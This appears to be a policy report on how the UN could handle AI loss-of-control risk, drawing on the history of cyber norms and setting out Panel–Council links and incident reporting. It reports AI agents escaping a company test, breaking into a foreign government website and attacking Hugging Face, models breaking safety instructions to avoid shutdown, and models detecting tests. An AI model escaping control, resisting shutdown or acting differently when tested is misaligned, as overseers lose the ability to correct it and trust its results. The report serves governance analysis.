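| Expert group, 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace |
| Expert group, 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Expert group, 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
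| Expert group, 2019–2021 | 25 | Guidance on how to apply the norms |
| Working group, 2019–2021 | Open to all | Support for the norms from the whole membership |
| Working group, 2021–2025 | Open to all | A directory of contacts and a permanent forum |

Under the 2015 norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams. They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and they should help when a country asks for assistance with an attack on its critical infrastructure. In December 2015 the Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, again without a vote.

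The next expert group failed in 2017 because its members could not agree on how to describe the right of self-defence and the laws of war in relation to cyber operations. Cuba's expert argued that the proposed text would legitimise turning cyberspace into a battlefield.

In 2018 the General Assembly approved competing proposals from Russia and the United States, voting 119 to 46 for Russia's working group and 138 to 12 for another expert group, which the United States wanted. In the Security Council, each country could have vetoed the other's plan. Both bodies reached consensus in 2021, though in the working group this meant only that no state objected strongly enough to block the report. Iran dissociated itself from parts of it but let it pass.

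The second working group continued during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security* that, after four years, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to create the UN's first permanent body for cyber security. The Assembly endorsed the report in Resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Meyer thinks that new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the attempt to set norms.

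### The Global Mechanism's first year

The new body, the Global Mechanism, holds a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years. It has two thematic groups, one for substantive problems and one for helping countries improve their defences. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity development, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* (2026).

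States spent much of the first session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, on procedure. They elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia didn't oppose her, but it objected that the UN had approved her candidacy beforehand through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). Iran and Russia also wanted the agenda to match the agreed mandate more precisely. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that the session closed without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the thematic groups.

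In April the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that if members took consensus to mean unanimity, the Mechanism could stall as its predecessor had. But many states value the consensus rule because it protects them from texts they can't accept.

At the substantive session in July, Russia argued for legally binding agreements and for improvements to the directory of national contacts, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the European Union preferred to start using the confidence-building measures that states had already agreed, such as better communication between governments. Russia was still asking for a treaty 28 years after its first resolution, and Western governments still wanted something else.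 But both wanted governments to be able to reach each other quickly in a crisis, which they would also need to do if an AI agent escaped.

UNODA's calendar puts the first meetings of the thematic groups on 7 to 11 December 2026.

### What the Council did in the meantime

The Council came to cyber security late and did little about it. Spain and Senegal convened an informal Arria-formula meeting in November 2016, and other members held several more. Estonia arranged the first formal meeting devoted to the subject, an open debate in June 2021 chaired by its prime minister, Kaja Kallas. South Korea held another open debate in June 2024. Neither debate produced a resolution or presidential statement. In November 2024 the head of the WHO briefed members on ransomware attacks on hospitals, but that meeting produced no text either.

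The Council has mentioned cyber security in resolutions on other subjects. In Resolution 2341 of 2017, on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists, it listed cyber security as part of that protection.

The Security Council did more about North Korea, where it already had sanctions to enforce. In March 2024, the panel of experts monitoring those sanctions reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion in all. The panel attributed specific attacks to a government, which none of the General Assembly's groups was assigned to do. Later that month, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. The Council can therefore investigate cyberattacks, but only as long as no permanent member objects.

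### Why governments preferred the Assembly

Cyber norms fit the General Assembly's role under Article 11 of the Charter, which lets it consider general principles of cooperation on peace and security, including those on disarmament. A norm against attacking power stations is a general principle, whereas the Security Council usually deals with a particular crisis.

Membership also mattered, because nearly every country depends on computer networks but only fifteen sit on the Council. This argument was weaker in the early years, when the expert groups had no more members than the Council. Many developing countries supported Russia's working group in 2018 partly because it would finally give them a seat.

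The veto would also have made it hard for the Council to act on cyber security. Western governments have accused Russia and China of major cyberattacks, and the United States has carried out its own, so several of the most active cyber powers could have blocked any Council text on the subject. In the Assembly's groups, every participant could block a report. This was slower but treated states equally. A majority of the Assembly could also start a new process after one had failed, as it did in 2018.

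Finally, many governments did not trust the Council to make general rules. Some had objected when it imposed binding rules on every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Governments could much more easily accept voluntary norms from the General Assembly, where they had a vote.

The same division has appeared over AI. Security Council Report noted in 2025 that some Council members want to discuss AI mainly in the Assembly and specialised forums to avoid duplication. Russia has made that argument since the Council's first AI meeting. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, took the opposite view in September 2025. According to the United Nations, he told members that the Council could lead the writing of rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people.

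### What the norms achieved

The norms gave governments an agreed standard to cite when they complained about an attack. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, which began about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. The EU said the attack went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Without the norms, Russia could have replied that it had never agreed to any such standard.

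The most practical result is the directory, which lists the diplomats and technical officials other governments can contact about a cyber incident. The working group agreed on the idea in July 2022, but the UN didn't launch the directory until May 2024. More than 100 states had joined by 2025.

But the norms don't bind anyone, and the UN has no body that decides who carried out a cyberattack. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly called on states to follow the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If the charges are right, Russia broke the norm against attacking critical infrastructure within months of its own expert helping to write it.

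Studies of how states behave have produced mixed results. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the share of government-backed attacks aimed at critical infrastructure had risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, largely because of Russia's operations against Ukraine and its allies. The figure covers only attacks that Microsoft detected. It also includes spying, which the norm forbids only if it causes damage, so it suggests poor compliance but does not measure it.

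A 2016 study by the security company FireEye found that intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China fell markedly from the middle of 2014. Some people credit a September 2015 deal in which Presidents Xi and Obama promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The fall began more than a year before that deal, so it must have had other causes too, perhaps including American criminal charges against Chinese officers in May 2014. Neither study can show how many attacks governments would have carried out without norms.

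### Military AI is already on this path

The First Committee has dealt with military AI much as it dealt with cyber security, through yearly resolutions that ask for views and meetings. It approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (Stop Killer Robots). In 2024 the General Assembly adopted another by 166 votes to 3 and called for consultations in New York (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In the same month it adopted a resolution on other military uses of AI, and in 2025 it adopted one on AI in nuclear command.

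The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the Assembly's votes of December 2025:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

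The third text, proposed by Mexico, demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it over the objections of four permanent members of the Security Council, where it could never have passed. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected less to the principle than to the Assembly telling them how to run their arsenals. Because the four objectors control most of the world's nuclear weapons, the vote changed little in practice.

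The United States supported the resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it a year later. It said the text risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The military AI resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that this was the first UN gathering on military AI and its implications for peace and security. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (South Korean government website, 2026) reports that the UN then adopted the resolution for the third year in a row.

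In October 2026, apparently at the committee stage, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The year before, the committee approved its text by 156 votes to 5 (Stop Killer Robots). Support is therefore broad and fairly stable, but two of the main military powers remain opposed.

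Actual negotiations would take place in Geneva among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus. When the push for a binding treaty failed there in November, they agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and negotiators argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m., according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some observers now want a process outside the convention.

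Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had proposed negotiations, told reporters that "diplomats are very slow".

### Would the model work for loss of control?

The most obvious objection to following the cyber process is that it was slow. An AI process that started in 2026 and moved at the same pace would produce its first list of norms in 2043.

But the Assembly can adopt a resolution in a single autumn, and it could have done so on cyber security if Russia and the United States had agreed on what they wanted. Much of the 17-year delay came from their dispute over whether to have a treaty at all. Governments have a similar dispute about AI. In November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a draft on the governance of civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance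 draft after divided vote* (2026). Such a narrow vote is a poor start for voluntary norms, which depend on governments wanting to follow them.

The second difficulty is that the cyber norms tell states how to behave, but the agent that got into the Australian government website belonged to an American company. The norm on territory applies only when a state "knowingly" allows wrongful acts. The American government may have known nothing about the escape, and a break-in that no state ordered may not be a wrongful act under international law. The norm on assistance fits better, since an affected government can ask for help wherever the attack comes from. But it covers malicious acts against critical infrastructure. A website with health statistics might not qualify, and it is unclear whether an agent that was only trying to finish a test acted maliciously.

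The 2021 expert group partly addressed this problem. It said that a government should notify the country that harmful activity seems to come from, and that this country should acknowledge the notice and make reasonable efforts to help find out what happened. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting the accusation, and a country is not responsible for an incident just because it started there. This approach would suit escaped AI agents quite well, because the United States could help Australia without admitting fault.

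The Assembly could extend these norms to AI in one resolution. It could ask governments to find out when their companies' AI agents enter foreign systems, to warn the countries affected and to help shut the agents down, whether or not anyone meant harm. The contacts in the cyber directory could pass on the warnings, although many would need advice from people who understand AI models.

Governments might also keep such norms better than they keep the cyber ones. A state may gain from attacking a foreign power grid, but hardly any government gains from losing control of its own companies' AI agents. Governments would be tempted to hide embarrassing incidents, but that is a smaller obstacle than a wish to cause them.

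The cyber model is harder to apply to companies, because they can take part in the UN's cyber talks only on terms that governments set. In 2022 governments, mainly Russia, blocked about thirty organisations, including Microsoft, from the working group. An AI process with the same rule could exclude the developer whose agents had escaped, along with the experts best able to explain why they escaped.

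The UN's disarmament research institute is trying another approach with military AI. Its head, Robin Geiss, said in October 2026 that it was preparing voluntary guidelines for industry and consulting defence companies, software developers and investors (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). All five permanent members have helped to fund the institute's new centre for AI, peace and security. Geiss also admitted that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", which is a basic problem for any norm on loss of control. A guideline with a simple trigger for reporting would avoid that problem.

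The Assembly route is therefore a reasonable way to write voluntary norms for AI incidents, if governments build on the cyber norms instead of starting with a decade of expert groups. It is much less useful in an emergency, because the First Committee meets in the autumn and the Global Mechanism's plenary meets once a year. If AI agents escaped in January, neither would normally be in session. The directory is available all year, but it only gives a government someone to call, and that person may not answer or may have no power over the company.

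## How is the work divided between the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Council?

The Scientific Panel assesses the evidence on AI, the Global Dialogue lets governments and others discuss it, and the Security Council can give orders if AI threatens peace. No UN body checks whether companies can control their systems, and the Panel has no formal way to take a warning to the Council. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Council in September 2026 at a meeting that France had chosen to call.

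### What the General Assembly asked for

The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records.

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". They can also write briefs on particular subjects when they think it necessary. The Panel can therefore tell governments that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but it isn't supposed to tell them to ban such systems. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to see a company's records.

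More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or employer. Of the Council's permanent members, China and the United States have two Panel members each, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom have one each. Germany also has two. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the Panel an overreach. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

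The Panel started work even though the United States voted against it. But much of the evidence it needs belongs to American companies, and the US government is unlikely to press them to share it with a body it opposed.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. Resolution 79/325 lists seven subjects for it, including safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, but doesn't mention loss of control. At the end of each meeting, the two co-chairs issue a summary, which governments don't negotiate.

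The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will go into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### The limit to non-military AI

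Resolution 79/325 confines the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Governments tightened this limit during the negotiations. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase described only the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, negotiators wrote that the resolution "focuses on" AI outside the military. In the fourth, they extended the limit to everything both bodies do, and that wording stayed in the final text.

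The limit is in the preamble, where UN resolutions normally give background rather than instructions, but the Panel treats it as binding. Its first report leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons, and also malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military.

The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, but the Panel can still study much of the risk of losing control of AI, because private companies build and test the most capable systems, mostly for civilian customers. For example, it could study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved no armed forces.

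The division is harder to apply when a civilian accident spreads to military systems. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and gets into a navy's supply system. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", but the Panel could reasonably argue that it may study this agent because nobody built it for war. To judge how close the accident came to starting a conflict, however, someone would have to find out how the navy's own AI reacted and whether officers mistook the intruder for an enemy. The Council would want those facts most, but the Panel may not be allowed to examine them. If an army lost control of its own version of a commercial model, the Panel would probably have to ignore the case, even if the technical fault was the same as in a civilian accident.

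### What the Panel concluded, and how sure it was

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites more than 380 sources on subjects from farming to children's rights. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release.

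The Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The Panel added that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. If this speeds up progress, people may find it harder to control systems that eventually outsmart them.

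The Panel said that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability or date.

The AI Panel also described its report as a "broad consensus" that didn't require every member to endorse every point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by comparison, attaches a level of confidence to its main findings, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI Panel worked faster without those steps, but readers can't tell how many of its forty members fully agreed with any given sentence about loss of control.

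The report lists seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on productivity and its use by non-state groups to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, but the Panel called the seven areas examples and elsewhere described keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem, so the omission doesn't mean the Panel is sure a catastrophe is coming.

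The evidence has some weaknesses:

- Laboratory tests show what models do in situations that researchers designed, but say less about how often they would do it in ordinary use.
- Several passages rely on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chaired that report too, so the two do not independently confirm each other.
- Some striking examples come from AI companies. The Panel complained that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Yet its example of a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system came from Anthropic, which built the model.

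When the report came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. The Panel called the problem behind this advice an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act.

The Panel had finished its report before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, as the Assembly's new session opened, the Panel published a brief on AI agents and the risks of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Panel used the brief to explain how OpenAI's agents had escaped and carried out the attack.

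The attack was stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the agents had harmed a real organisation. But one case shows only that such an attack can happen, not how often agents escape or whether people could stop more capable ones as easily. The Panel also had to rely on what the companies and outside investigators were willing to disclose. It published the brief about two months after the attack, which is quick for a scientific body but far too slow for an emergency.

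### What the Geneva meeting achieved

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

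By either figure, the Dialogue was far more representative than the fifteen-member Council. It also included governments that other talks leave out. The Panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

The Panel presented its report on the first day, so governments heard its warnings about control. Safe AI was also one of the meeting's four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. But safety doesn't seem to have been a priority for most participants. CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary lists the recurring themes as unequal access to AI, weak capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs also saw "four areas of emerging convergence", and the first two were AI's promise for development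 and the gap between countries, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

These priorities are understandable. A government whose universities can't afford computing power may worry more about being left out of AI than about someone in California losing control of it. The Assembly also told the Dialogue to help with development and digital divides. The attack on Hugging Face was not yet public, so nobody could cite it as a reason to change the agenda.

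IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, had hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. He also asked for AI that is safe by design and under meaningful human oversight. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, campaign groups called the Dialogue a welcome beginning but asked for a more inclusive and effective second meeting. Governments can discuss the incidents of 2026 at that meeting, which will take place in New York in May 2027.

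### Which functions have a home

A proper institutional home for loss-of-control risk would gather evidence, raise alarms, set rules, check compliance and respond to emergencies. Five UN bodies or officials could each do part of this:

| Function | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | First Committee | Security Council | Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Reviews published research | Shares experience | Asks states for their views | Could investigate, but has not | Has his own scientific advisers |
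| Raise an alarm | Can publish a brief at any time | Meets once a year | Meets in the autumn | Can hold a public meeting | Can speak publicly or use Article 99 |
| Set rules | Must not prescribe policy | Common understandings planned for 2027 | Can propose voluntary norms | Can issue binding orders, but has issued none on AI | Can only propose |
| Check compliance | No | No | No | Could create a committee, but has not | No |
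| Respond to an emergency | No | No | No | Can meet within hours, but has no plan for AI | Can bring governments and companies together |

Raising the alarm is the best-covered task. Several bodies share responsibility for evidence, but all depend on what companies and governments disclose. There are almost no rules on loss of control yet, because the First Committee has concentrated on military AI and cyber security and the Dialogue has not agreed on anything. No one checks compliance. In an emergency, the Council and the Secretary-General could call people together, but they would have to improvise.

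The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board partly makes up for the limits on the Panel, because it is a separate group and Resolution 79/325 doesn't apply to it. The board warned in the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* that deception by AI can result in loss of control and "could pose significant global risks". The board could also advise him on an accident that had spread to military systems, though it would have no more right to secret information than the Panel has.

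The division between military and civilian AI leaves a gap. The Dialogue covers civilian systems, and the First Committee covers disarmament and international security. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign government's network, a civilian system would have caused a security problem, and each forum could leave it to the other. Egriselda López of El Salvador has worked on both sides, as co-chair of the Geneva Dialogue and chair of the UN's new cyber security forum, but this link may not last because the Assembly's president can appoint different co-chairs for each Dialogue.

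Under the Charter, the Council and the Secretary-General can deal with any threat to peace, regardless of who built the technology involved or why. This is a good reason to link the Scientific Panel to the Council, even if the Council never writes rules for AI.

### How a warning could reach the Council

Under Resolution 79/325, the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution doesn't mention the Security Council.

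The International Atomic Energy Agency has a clearer duty. Its statute requires it to notify the Council if its work raises questions that fall within the Council's responsibilities. The Panel has no such duty, so someone else has to carry its warning:

1. A Council member can invite the Panel's co-chairs. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules allows the Council to hear anyone it considers competent to supply information.
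2. Any UN member can read a Panel brief and bring the danger to the Council itself.
3. The Assembly can alert the Council under Article 11(3) of the Charter to a situation that is likely to endanger peace.
4. The Secretary-General can write to the Council under Article 99.

All four are legally simple, but each requires a government or the Secretary-General to be willing to act, even when the warning concerns an American or Chinese company.

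Bengio's briefing is the only time so far that a Panel co-chair has addressed the Council about loss of control. It shows that the first route can work quickly, since ministers heard from him within weeks of the Panel's brief on AI agents. He could also describe incidents that many of them had only read about. But he was there because France held the presidency and cared about the subject.

It was also unclear whom he was speaking for. Xinhua identified him as co-chair of the Panel, and his description of the agents' behaviour matched the Panel's work. But he also asked for international agreements and licences for frontier AI. The Panel isn't supposed to prescribe policy, so those requests are best understood as his own. If ministers thought that forty scientists from 37 countries had endorsed licensing, they were giving the proposal more authority than it had. The United States would also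 have another reason to ignore the Panel's evidence if it decided that the Panel was campaigning for regulation.

A formal route could help with this, because the co-chairs could then present only what the Panel had agreed on and Bengio could argue for licences elsewhere.

### Regular briefings to the Council

The simplest way to connect the Panel and the Council would be for the Panel's co-chairs to brief the Council once or twice a year, and again after a serious incident. This would build on Slovenia's 2025 proposal for regular briefings by the Secretary-General. The briefings could start without changing Resolution 79/325, which restricts the Panel's subjects but doesn't forbid it to speak to the Council. The Panel said in its report that it was ready to take on new tasks from member states.

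There are three serious objections. Russia thinks the Council duplicates other bodies' work on AI, and it could say that every government can hear the Panel in the Assembly. The United States would probably object to giving a larger role to a Panel it voted against. Scientists who know they will face the permanent members might soften their findings, especially those about companies in those countries.

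The duplication objection is the weakest, because the Assembly can't order anyone to act in an emergency. The danger to the Panel's independence is more serious, but the Panel could reduce it by publishing each brief before speaking to the Council, so that everyone could see if the co-chairs left something out. Regular briefings would still help only with raising alarms and providing evidence, and wouldn't give the Panel access to anything companies keep secret.

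### Shared incident reports

A common system for reporting AI incidents would address that secrecy more directly. Speakers at the September meeting proposed different systems. Xinhua reported that Amodei suggested countries notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue went furthest, proposing to require companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

Complete records would help scientists see at which step an agent first ignored its instructions. They could also help attackers, because a record of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it. Companies would worry about lawsuits and trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to give full records to their own government, which would pass on a summary to affected countries immediately and to the Panel later. That would work only if governments were honest about incidents that embarrassed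 their own companies.

Parts of a system for reporting AI incidents already exist. The Panel points out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of incidents, and that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments at a summit France hosted that summer also discussed sharing incident reports.

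Critics could reasonably ask why the UN needs another system. One reason is that the OECD has fewer than forty members, and China isn't one of them. Another is that a public database helps researchers find patterns over several years, but a government whose hospitals are under attack needs a warning the same day. The UN could build the warning system and leave the database to others.

A reporting system would need an agreed definition of an incident, and the consultations before the 2027 Dialogue would be a good place to write one.

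### A permanent forum or a new agency

The Panel favours more regular contact between frontier developers, governments and scientists. It thinks existing summits and standards bodies are useful but too occasional, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more detailed plan, in which the Dialogue would identify priorities and turn them into a global roadmap for AI governance.

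Guterres supports building on the existing Panel and Dialogue. He told the Council in November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, and that governments "must use them to build effective cooperation", according to Xinhua.

A forum can help people agree, but it can't make a company open its records. If AI companies and governments met all year instead of for two days, they might only produce more statements. Companies could also use the forum to influence rules they would later have to follow. But excluding developers would make the rules worse, because they know things about their models that diplomats don't.

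Of these proposals, only a new agency could check compliance. It could employ inspectors, test models and report violations to the Council. It could also have staff on call at night, unlike the Scientific Panel, whose forty experts work part-time. The Secretary-General's advisory body considered an agency but didn't recommend one for now.

The usual objections to an inspection agency are cost, delay and American opposition. The Panel's report suggests another objection, that verification (checking whether an AI system works as intended) is still an open problem. Inspectors would often be testing models that may detect that they are being tested. An agency that declared such a model safe might do harm by making governments overconfident.

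One argument for giving a new agency simple tasks first is that it could do them without claiming to know what AI models would do in every situation. It could check whether a company reports its incidents, prevents unauthorized access to its models and monitors its AI agents. Even these checks would require the United States and China to let in inspectors, which neither has offered to do.

### The 2027 review

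Governments could use the review of the Global Digital Compact to create a formal link between the Panel and the Council. The Assembly could add a sentence to the Panel's mandate allowing its co-chairs to notify the Secretary-General and the Council if they find evidence of a danger to international peace. It could also state that the non-military limit doesn't stop the Panel from studying civilian systems that get into military ones. Neither change would need the Council's approval, so no country could veto it.

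Supporters might still prefer to leave the text unchanged. If governments reopen it, the Panel's opponents can propose a shorter list of subjects or a smaller budget, and countries that care mostly about development may give up safety provisions in exchange for something they want more. The Assembly appointed the Panel by a large majority, with 117 governments in favor. This suggests that the Panel's existence is fairly safe, but it is less clear that as many governments would vote to let it warn the Security Council.
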